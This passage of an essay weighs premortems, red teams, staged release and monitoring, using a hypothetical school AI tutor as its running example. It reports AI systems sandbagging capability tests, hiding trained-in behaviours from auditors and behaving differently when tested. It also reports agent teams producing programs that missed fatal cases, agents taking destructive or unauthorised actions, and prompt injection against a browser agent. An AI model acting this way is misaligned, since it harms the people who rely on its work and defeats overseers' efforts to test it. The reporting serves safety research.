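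Other researchers use imagined failures to improve what a model does next. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) told models to list possible harms, work out the consequences, and then write an answer that avoided them. On harmful requests about law, medicine and finance, this lowered one small model's harmfulness from 3.38 to 2.17 on a scale from 1 to 5, as judged by other language models. But an ordinary safety instruction lowered it to 2.64, so more than half of the improvement did not require a list of harms. The judges also scored only the answers, so a model could score well after listing the wrong harms.

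The largest gains come from simulations. In *SIMMER* (2026), language models wrote step-by-step plans for tasks in a simulated world, where software could check whether each plan failed. Asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to first imagine how a plan might go wrong cut immediate failures by 73–80% and latent ones by 69–72%. Asking them instead to criticise and revise their own plans cut failures by only a little over 40%. Weaker models gained less from imagining failures, and some did no better, or did worse, when they criticised their own plans.

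These are real improvements in the plans, but a simulated world contains only the kinds of failure its designers put there. *PreFlect* (2026) warns that a model's criticism of a plan it has not yet tried can be unreliable or too speculative. To address this, it proposes comparing the model's past successes with its past failures and giving the model a list of common errors before it reviews a new plan.

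### What insiders still miss

When everyone writes in silence, a junior employee's worry gets the same space as the director's. This helps bring out what the team already knows, but it doesn't add to that knowledge. If nobody planning the AI tutor has ever worked in child protection, they may all miss the possibility that a pupil will tell the tutor about violence at home. Announcing the failure more dramatically won't help, and neither will inviting five more maths teachers, because extra reviewers add little when they all lack the same knowledge.

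EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. This seems sensible, especially if that person knows about the people the plan will affect. It also makes the premortem more like a review by outside critics.

In a premortem, participants imagine that the project has failed and explain why. This can draw even the right people's attention away from side effects, because many technologies do harm while succeeding. CFCs, for example, were excellent refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer. If the chemists of 1930 had held a premortem, they would probably have written that the gas leaked, cost too much or corroded the pipes, all of which concern whether the product worked.

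A leader could deal with this by adding a second round, in which the team imagines that the AI tutor has met all its targets and the schools still regret buying it. With exam results up and money saved, the team would have to look for the trouble elsewhere, perhaps in what pupils type to the tutor late at night. The trials in which people imagined success did not test such a round, because participants had to explain the success rather than name the harm that came with it.

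## Evidence on red-team reviews

In a red-team review, an organisation assigns people to find faults in a plan or system they did not build. This gives outsiders a larger role than inviting one to a premortem, where insiders still write most of the list. For the AI tutor, the school system might hire a retired child-protection officer, a maths teacher from another district and a computer security tester. It could give them pupil accounts for a month and ask how a child might come to harm. The child-protection officer would probably think of a pupil telling the tutor about violence at home.

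### Where red teams come from

The term "red team" dates from the 1960s, when American planners ran war games in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The job has since broadened, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes a red cell, which plays an adversary, from a red team, which challenges an organisation's own plans and assumptions.

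Even in the armed forces, red teams have a mixed record. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by advisers to the US Department of Defense (DoD), describes the usual ways they fail. Some teams try to work out what their sponsor wants to hear. Others have too little contact with the programme they are criticising. Several of the advisers had served on red teams and said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective. Some teams do good work that nobody with authority acts on. A red team therefore needs independence, access to the programme, a clear brief, and someone who has to respond to its findings.

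Since the early 1970s, the US Navy has had a team that looks for weaknesses an enemy could exploit in its missile submarines. The team can see the details of the submarine programme and is free to criticise it. It reports to a senior official outside the programme who can order changes.

A red team on missile defence had less influence. About six young engineers at a time, with no secret information, tried to defeat American missile defences using ordinary commercial equipment. Several of their devices worked in flight tests, but the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the programme had changed much as a result.

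The board also found that managers often call in a red team too late, when they have already spent so much that changing direction is painful. This is Collingridge's control dilemma on a small scale. But a harsh review at the start can kill a promising idea. The school system would do best to hold its review after the supplier has a working tutor and before anyone signs the five-year contract.

Formal red teams take time to assemble, and many organisations lack the resources to use one for every decision. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore now puts more emphasis on a "red team mindset", in which staff use quick versions of the techniques on their own work. This takes few resources and may well catch errors of logic, but people who review their own plan are not independent and bring their own blind spots to the review.

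### Assigned and sincere dissent

Members of a red team disagree because it is their job, and psychologists have studied whether assigned disagreement works as well as real disagreement. Much of the early research was on devil's advocacy, in which one person must criticise a plan. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments in 1990 and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier studies also found a benefit from dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

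Those studies compared criticism with expert advice that nobody challenged. They are good evidence that some criticism is better than none, but they don't show whether a sincere critic would have done better still.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this directly. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people agreed that the sum should be low. In some groups, another person argued for a high sum. This was presented either as that person's true opinion or as a role the experimenter had assigned. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, and the dissenter's arguments were identical in both versions.

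Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for the opinion they already held. Hearing the devil's advocate seems to have made them more confident, although a red team is meant to make people less sure of their views.

In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, counted and graded the solutions people produced. They tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one who really held the assigned view, and one who really held the opposite view. A sincere dissenter did better than all three. Surprisingly, even an advocate who believed the argument was less effective when assigned to make it. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*,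 is that real disagreement stimulates thought, whereas nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

Role-play may still help when people already have doubts. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three make a series of decisions about dividing money between two options, to test whether a devil's advocate would stop them from persisting with a losing choice. The advocate made groups less likely to persist when their members had disagreed before the discussion began. Perhaps the advocate made it easier for the others to say what they already thought, as Klein believes a premortem does.

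President Kennedy used sincere dissent during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His advisers disagreed about the State Department's draft reply to a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy sent two critics of the draft, his brother Robert and Theodore Sorensen, into another room to write an alternative, which he signed.

Sincere dissenters can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, examine its secret evidence on the Soviet Union. Several of them already believed that the agency was underestimating Soviet power. Historians generally think that the group, though independent and sincere, greatly exaggerated the threat. The school system should look for reviewers who honestly doubt the tutor, and ask them for evidence.

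A reviewer's sincerity matters much less when the reviewer can demonstrate the fault than when people have only arguments to judge, as Nemeth's participants did. If the security tester produces a conversation in which the tutor did a pupil's entire homework, the school board has no reason to care what the tester privately thinks of AI.

### Red teams in AI companies

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a conference for hackers, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever held, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) explains that in AI the term covers both probing a system's security as an attacker would and provoking a model into giving harmful or incorrect answers.

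In a typical review before release, the developer decides which harms to look for and gives testers early access to the model. The testers try to produce those harms and record what happens. The developer then retrains the model or adds safeguards, and the testers try again. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, for example, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test it, in fields such as cybersecurity and international security.

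Microsoft had red-teamed more than 100 AI products by January 2025. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends imitating real attacks on the complete product, not just running standard safety tests on the model inside it. In the school system, that would mean examining the pupils' accounts, the stored conversations and the page where teachers read them, as well as the tutor's answers. The product could show one child's conversations to another even if the model never said anything harmful.

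The long list of products Microsoft has red-teamed shows that the practice is now routine at a large company. The share of faults the teams found is unknown, because nobody knows how many there were in total.

### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw and counting how often other people find it. In an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, three of four teams found a hidden aim that colleagues had trained into a language model. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its training data and inner workings. One failure is weak evidence, but it fits the Defense Science Board's view that red teams need access.

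A later exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was much harder. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model that sandbags, meaning it does worse on these tests than it could, might therefore go on sale with too few. In the exercise, one team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

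A second team of three or four people then spent up to 160 combined hours trying to identify the two abnormal models among the five. They found one but also wrongly accused all three normal models, so only one of their four accusations was correct. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, they judged two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

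This result comes from a single team whose opponents had set out to fool it, so it can't provide a general success rate. The false accusations are still worrying, because a red team that reports every oddity as a danger will soon have the same problem as a list of 120 warnings of which 99 are false.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) collected far more data by using an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained each model not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

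The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only talk to the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Success varied widely between behaviours. Through conversation alone, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries of test conversations held by another program, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. The summaries lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, but an organisation that used both methods might find more than with either alone, because they missed different behaviours.

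How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered even more. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but in only about 31% (inferred from the overall average) on models that had learned it from examples. A developer whose model picks up an unwanted behaviour by accident won't have a set of documents describing it, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

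In other ways the test was easier than real life. The agent was told that there was one behaviour to find, and ten guesses is generous. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better. Models with accidental faults also aren't usually trained to hide them.

### What a red team is likely to miss

Red teams are best at finding misuse and sudden failures, because a tester can see these happen. The security tester can learn in an afternoon whether the tutor will give a pupil dangerous instructions, but even a month of testing can't show whether pupils will have stopped attempting hard problems by the following spring. A reviewer who suspects they will have stopped can't show the board a conversation with the tutor as evidence and must rely on argument. Nemeth's findings about sincerity matter most in such cases.

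Most AI red teams don't look for such effects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticises them for concentrating on technical weaknesses in models. This focus leaves out a lot, because 59% of the child-related incidents described earlier resulted mainly from how people or organisations deployed a system.

The brief largely determines what a red team finds. Before attacking Pearl Harbor in 1941, Japanese officers used war games to plan how to destroy American battleships. According to the Defense Science Board, they did not use the games to examine whether ships were the right target. The attack left the fuel stores and repair yards largely intact, and the US Navy recovered much faster than it could have without them. Hindsight makes the mistake look more obvious than it was. Still, more war games about sinking battleships would not have revealed it. Similarly, OpenAI would not have caught the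 flattery in its GPT-4o update by running more of its usual tests, since none of the formal ones measured it.

Taylor and colleagues point out that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that behaves well in a red-team review may therefore not behave as well in normal use.

### When several AI agents work together

A red team that tests one model at a time can also miss problems that arise only when models work in groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

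Nobody could have met both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people:

Lowest average cost = (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The researchers wanted to see which goal the models would sacrifice. In some trials one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The teams' programs missed about 17 more patients out of 28, and the instructions had stated that a missed case was fatal.

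On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A red team could therefore have tested a single agent thoroughly, and even a team of agents on the news task, without learning how badly a team of agents would perform on the sepsis task.

Records of the agents' work suggest a reason for the gap between single agents and teams. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice the harm, and less likely to fix it if they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but explained the gap on the news task less well. Each agent kept to its own part of the job. Developers often want this, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also cause trouble.

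Having agents review each other's work did not reliably solve the problem, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most effective approach combined safety requirements that the manager wrote down at the start with one agent who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and had the power to change any part of it. Criticism from other agents, like criticism from human red teams, seems to achieve little unless somebody has the authority to act on it.

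All the agents were Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. Even so, red teams should test agents as a group if customers will use them as a group. Srinivasan and colleagues cite one such test from 2026, in which Natalie Shapira and colleagues red-teamed AI agents in a live laboratory for several weeks and saw them comply with unauthorised requests and take destructive actions.

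### The charge of "security theater"

Some critics think that AI companies use red teaming largely for show. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined recent exercises and the research on them, and concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that a company can acknowledge any public concern and then point to its red team as proof that it is already addressing it. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, this may reassure investors and governments as much as it does the public.

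In 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a large exercise that was supposed to give the red team, which played the enemy, some freedom to act. The organisers arranged events so that it had none, and the Defense Science Board judged the exercise to be more a demonstration than an experiment.

Outsiders find it hard to tell a real review from one done for show, because a company that searched hard and found nothing can publish the same statement as one that barely looked. But this is mostly a criticism of how companies carry out and report red teaming. Feffer and colleagues accept that it may work well out of public view, and offer questions to help organisers plan a review. Clear briefs, access for outsiders and published findings would answer much of the criticism. Readers can see from a published brief what the testers did not look for. Outside testers have less to lose if the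 product is late, and published findings let others check whether the company fixed the faults.

Governments can require some disclosure of red-team reviews. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the riskiest AI models to share their red-team test results with the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Publishing red-team reviews has drawbacks, however. The Defense Science Board lists leaks among the reasons red teams fail, because decision-makers lose confidence in a team that passes its findings to outsiders. A detailed description of a weakness could also help an attacker. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the brief, the testers' affiliations, the hours they spent and the number of serious faults they found, but withhold the details of each fault at least until the company has fixed it.

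AI companies could also list the releases they delayed, limited or cancelled because of a red team's findings. The US Air Force's red team similarly counts it as a success when its data change a development plan or a purchase. If a company's list stayed empty for years while users kept finding serious faults, the critics would have a strong case.

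## Evidence on staged release, monitoring and reversibility

Scenario exercises, premortems and red-team reviews find a harm only if somebody thinks of it or provokes it before release. David Collingridge expected people to keep missing harms, so his answer to the control dilemma was to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his view that a decision is easy to correct if "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and costs little to undo.

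### Choosing what can be corrected

Genus and Stirling collect the more specific criteria that Collingridge gave. A school system buying an AI tutor could apply them like this:

| Criterion | Choice for the AI tutor |
|---|---|
| Errors come to light quickly | Give pupils a supervised test every term |
| A remedy costs little | Sign a yearly contract |
| Fixed costs are low | Use the computers the schools already have |
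| Units are small | Let each school start or stop separately |
| Alternatives stay available | Keep half the human tutors |

Collingridge studied several technologies that fail these tests, including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. They take years to build, come in large and expensive units, and depend on specialised infrastructure. Large units can be cheaper if all goes well, so a buyer who wants the option to change plans later must give up some savings.

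Croy objects that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much to spend on monitoring. Someone in 1908 who could not predict air pollution from cars also could not have worked out what monitoring it would cost, or whether the damage would justify the expense.

The school system has the same problem. Suppose the five-year contract costs £1 million a year and a yearly contract costs 15% more. If the schools keep the tutor for all five years, the yearly contract costs them an extra £750,000. If they give it up after three, they pay £3.45 million instead of £5 million, saving £1.55 million. The yearly contract has the lower expected cost only if the chance of giving up the tutor after three years is above about 33% (0.75 ÷ 2.30).

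Croy is right that the schools need to estimate that chance, but they can do so without knowing what will go wrong. For example, they could check how many of their last twenty software purchases they abandoned within three years. If pupils might be harmed, the yearly contract would be worth buying even at a lower chance.

Competition is another obstacle. Croy points out that a less flexible choice can be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS or a rush to be first in the market. A company that spends a year testing its product on a few thousand people must also explain a year of low sales to its investors. In Arthur's model of lock-in, a rival that got far enough ahead during that year would keep the market permanently. Real leads are less secure, and Sony lost its lead with Betamax, so companies may overestimate how much they would lose by waiting. Caution is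 easier for a company when the law requires it of every competitor, as it does of drug companies.

### How many users a stage needs

In a staged release, a company gives a technology to a growing number of users and checks for harm before each increase. If a harm strikes a share *p* of users, and each user's risk is independent, then among *n* users:

Chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

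For a harm that strikes 1 user in 100,000, the results are:

| Users so far | Chance of at least one case | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

If a product harms one user in 100,000, the rule of three implies that a company needs about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the company paused at that point and noticed the problem, the product would have harmed about three people, compared with about 5,000 if it had been released to 500 million at once.

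But the company may not notice. If users report only one case in ten, it needs 3 million users for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. One report may also look like a coincidence. For a 95% chance of hearing about at least three cases, the company needs about 630,000 users even if every case is reported.

A staged release can completely miss harms that develop slowly. If a company starts with 1,000 users and doubles the number every month, it has 524 million after 19 months. If a harm takes two years to develop, the first cases appear five months after that, when all of those people have been exposed. Longer stages would help with a harm that takes two years, but no company will wait the decades needed to rule out a disease like mesothelioma.

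Other harms appear only when a large share of the population uses the technology. If a navigation app sends 1% of drivers down a quiet street to avoid a traffic jam, those drivers save time and the residents hardly notice, but if it sends half of them, the quiet street becomes jammed too. A trial with 1,000 users scattered across the country would show only the benefit.

A company could catch some of these effects by releasing the app to everyone in one town first. It would still miss effects on national institutions, such as the News Feed's influence on what political parties write.

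### What monitoring has found

Monitoring after release sometimes finds nothing new. From 1995, South Korea required drug companies to study newly approved drugs in ordinary patients. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* (Wolter, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 such studies that Pfizer ran between 2000 and 2024. The studies enrolled 21,179 patients and lasted 3.8 years on average, but none produced an important new safety finding. Korea abolished the general requirement in February 2025 and now expects a study only when there is a specific question to answer.

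These studies were poorly suited to finding new harms. The regulator usually set a target of 600 or 3,000 patients, and 14 of the 24 studies missed their targets. A study of 600 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 2,000. The studies also had no comparison groups, so it was hard to tell whether a drug or an illness had caused a problem. In one study of a cancer drug, 35% of patients had a suspected reaction that was not on the label, yet the study's report concluded that the results were consistent with what was already known. Wolter and colleagues, who all work for Pfizer, relied on the conclusions in such reports.

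Korea's new approach should waste less effort. But researchers can't design a study to answer a specific question about a harm nobody has thought of, so discovering such harms will depend more on ordinary reports from doctors and patients.

Short reports from staff were more productive in a German radiotherapy department, which Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*. The department had already used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list 23 ways its standard treatment could go wrong. From September 2022, staff could report any of these failures by pressing its button on a web page, which also had a button for new issues.

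They sent in 304 reports in about 15 months, of which 133 were relevant to the list. Of those, 91 (68%) matched a failure already on it, close to the coverage of 59% and 66% in the two British hospital studies. The other 42 reports led the department to add 16 failures. Twelve of the original 23 failures did not appear in any report.

The added failures had about the same risk scores as the original ones. In the highest-scoring failure, a clerk mistypes a returning patient's details, can't find the old file and creates a second one, so doctors could overlook the patient's earlier radiation. In another, an AI model that the department used for research might mark a bleed as a tumour.

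Kornek and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether patients became safer. Only six of the 304 reports described an adverse event, while 266 described inconveniences such as a repeated scan. But the reports of inconveniences let the department improve its list without waiting for a serious accident.

### Trials of AI tutors

Even good monitoring often can't show whether a technology caused what happened to its users. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 pupils in Arizona who had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it did better in a later test than similar pupils who used it less, but this may be because they were more motivated.

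A staged release can show what effects a technology has if the organisers randomly choose who gets it first, then compare those people with those still waiting. Two recent trials of AI tutors used random assignment and found opposite results.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used Google's Gemini in some lessons for eight weeks. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a trial at the University of Maryland, which had built a study assistant that answers questions using a course's own materials. The provost asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

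| | Sierra Leone | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 | 2,379 |
| Who got the tutor | A random half of the classes | Students of 15 professors, chosen at random from 30 |
| How they used it | In pairs, in lessons planned by their teacher | Whenever they chose |
| Take-up | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | About 15% used it at all |
| Effect on results | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations | Grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

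The gain in Sierra Leone would move a pupil from the middle of the year group to the 60th percentile, though the true effect could plausibly be between 0.03 and 0.49 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company set and ran the exams.

The trial also found that the tutor had the side effect of widening the gap between stronger and weaker pupils. A pupil who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who began the same distance below average gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI say that new educational technology often widens such gaps, and that they want to narrow them.

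The Maryland result is harder to interpret. The 0.37 figure comes from comparing sections of the same course. The estimated fall across all courses was 0.29, which met only a loose standard of statistical significance. Students with access to the assistant also participated much less in online course activities, such as discussions and quizzes.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that a tool so few students used could have lowered grades so much. If it affected only the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a middling student into the bottom 1%. With only 30 professors in the trial, chance differences between them are a more likely explanation. The trial is also weak evidence about tutoring, because only two professors ended the term with the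 assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it.

The trial was still worth running, because the university learned that few students wanted the assistant and found no sign that it helped. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is holding off on a wider release. If the university had given the assistant to everyone at once, it would have had no comparison group, and the professors might have attributed any rise or fall in grades to the assistant.

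Monitoring can also miss effects that it does not measure. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 7,200 students took part in a trial of AI tools designed by their own instructors. The tools improved scores in supervised exams but did not change students' activity or their ratings of the course, so a university that monitored only activity and ratings would have missed the improvement.

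A technology can also affect people who never use it. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial in which some teachers got an AI teaching assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and the students of weaker teachers also scored lower in final exams. Reading the teachers' conversations with the assistant could not have revealed these effects.

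Since the results vary so much with how people use a tutor, the school system has good reason to run its own trial, perhaps by giving the tutor to a random half of its schools for a year. If a pupil told the tutor about violence at home, the school system might learn of it from the conversations, but not from exam results alone. In Sierra Leone, the researchers analysed all 113,344 messages and found that 2.6% of them, about 2,900, came from conversations that had strayed off topic. Reading such messages would be a good way to find out what else children use a tutor for. But the researchers had removed personal details to protect the pupils' privacy, so they could not have identified a child who needed help. The school system would have to decide beforehand who would be able to identify such a child.

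### Staged access and recall of AI models

AI developers can correct some mistakes far more cheaply than carmakers can, because they run many of their models on computers they control. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but began withdrawing it within days, and users didn't have to return anything.

Developers also release some products in stages. In August 2025 Anthropic first gave 1,000 paying users a version of Claude that could act inside a web browser. It worried most that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the model. In Anthropic's own tests, such attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time after it added safeguards. A group of 1,000 is too small to reveal rare harms, and it may reveal even less about attacks, because criminals have little reason to target a product with so few users.

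Developers sometimes limit who gets a model as well as how many people do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. This seems sensible, but releasing a model only to trusted organisations provides little evidence about what less trustworthy users would do with it.

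Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A California law signed the following month gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. These duties should help fill the gaps in press reports, but they cover only severe events. A company would not have to report, for example, that pupils had stopped attempting hard problems. The German hospital learned of many new failures from reports that laws like these would not require.

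The maker of an open-weight model can't recall it once people have downloaded it. In November 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where developers could try it, after a US senator complained that it had made up allegations about her. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could still use it.

Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes the same difficulty with cheap gene-editing kits. Once thousands of hobbyists have a capability, he argues, society can only hope for the best, so any control has to come earlier, during research and development. He adds that such early controls are based on weak knowledge, so they must be easy to tighten or loosen later.

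Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but developers can delay this step. A developer could run the model on its own computers for six months, watch what users do, and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. However, it would learn little in six months about harms that develop slowly, or about what people will do once they have the weights and can remove the model's safeguards much more easily.
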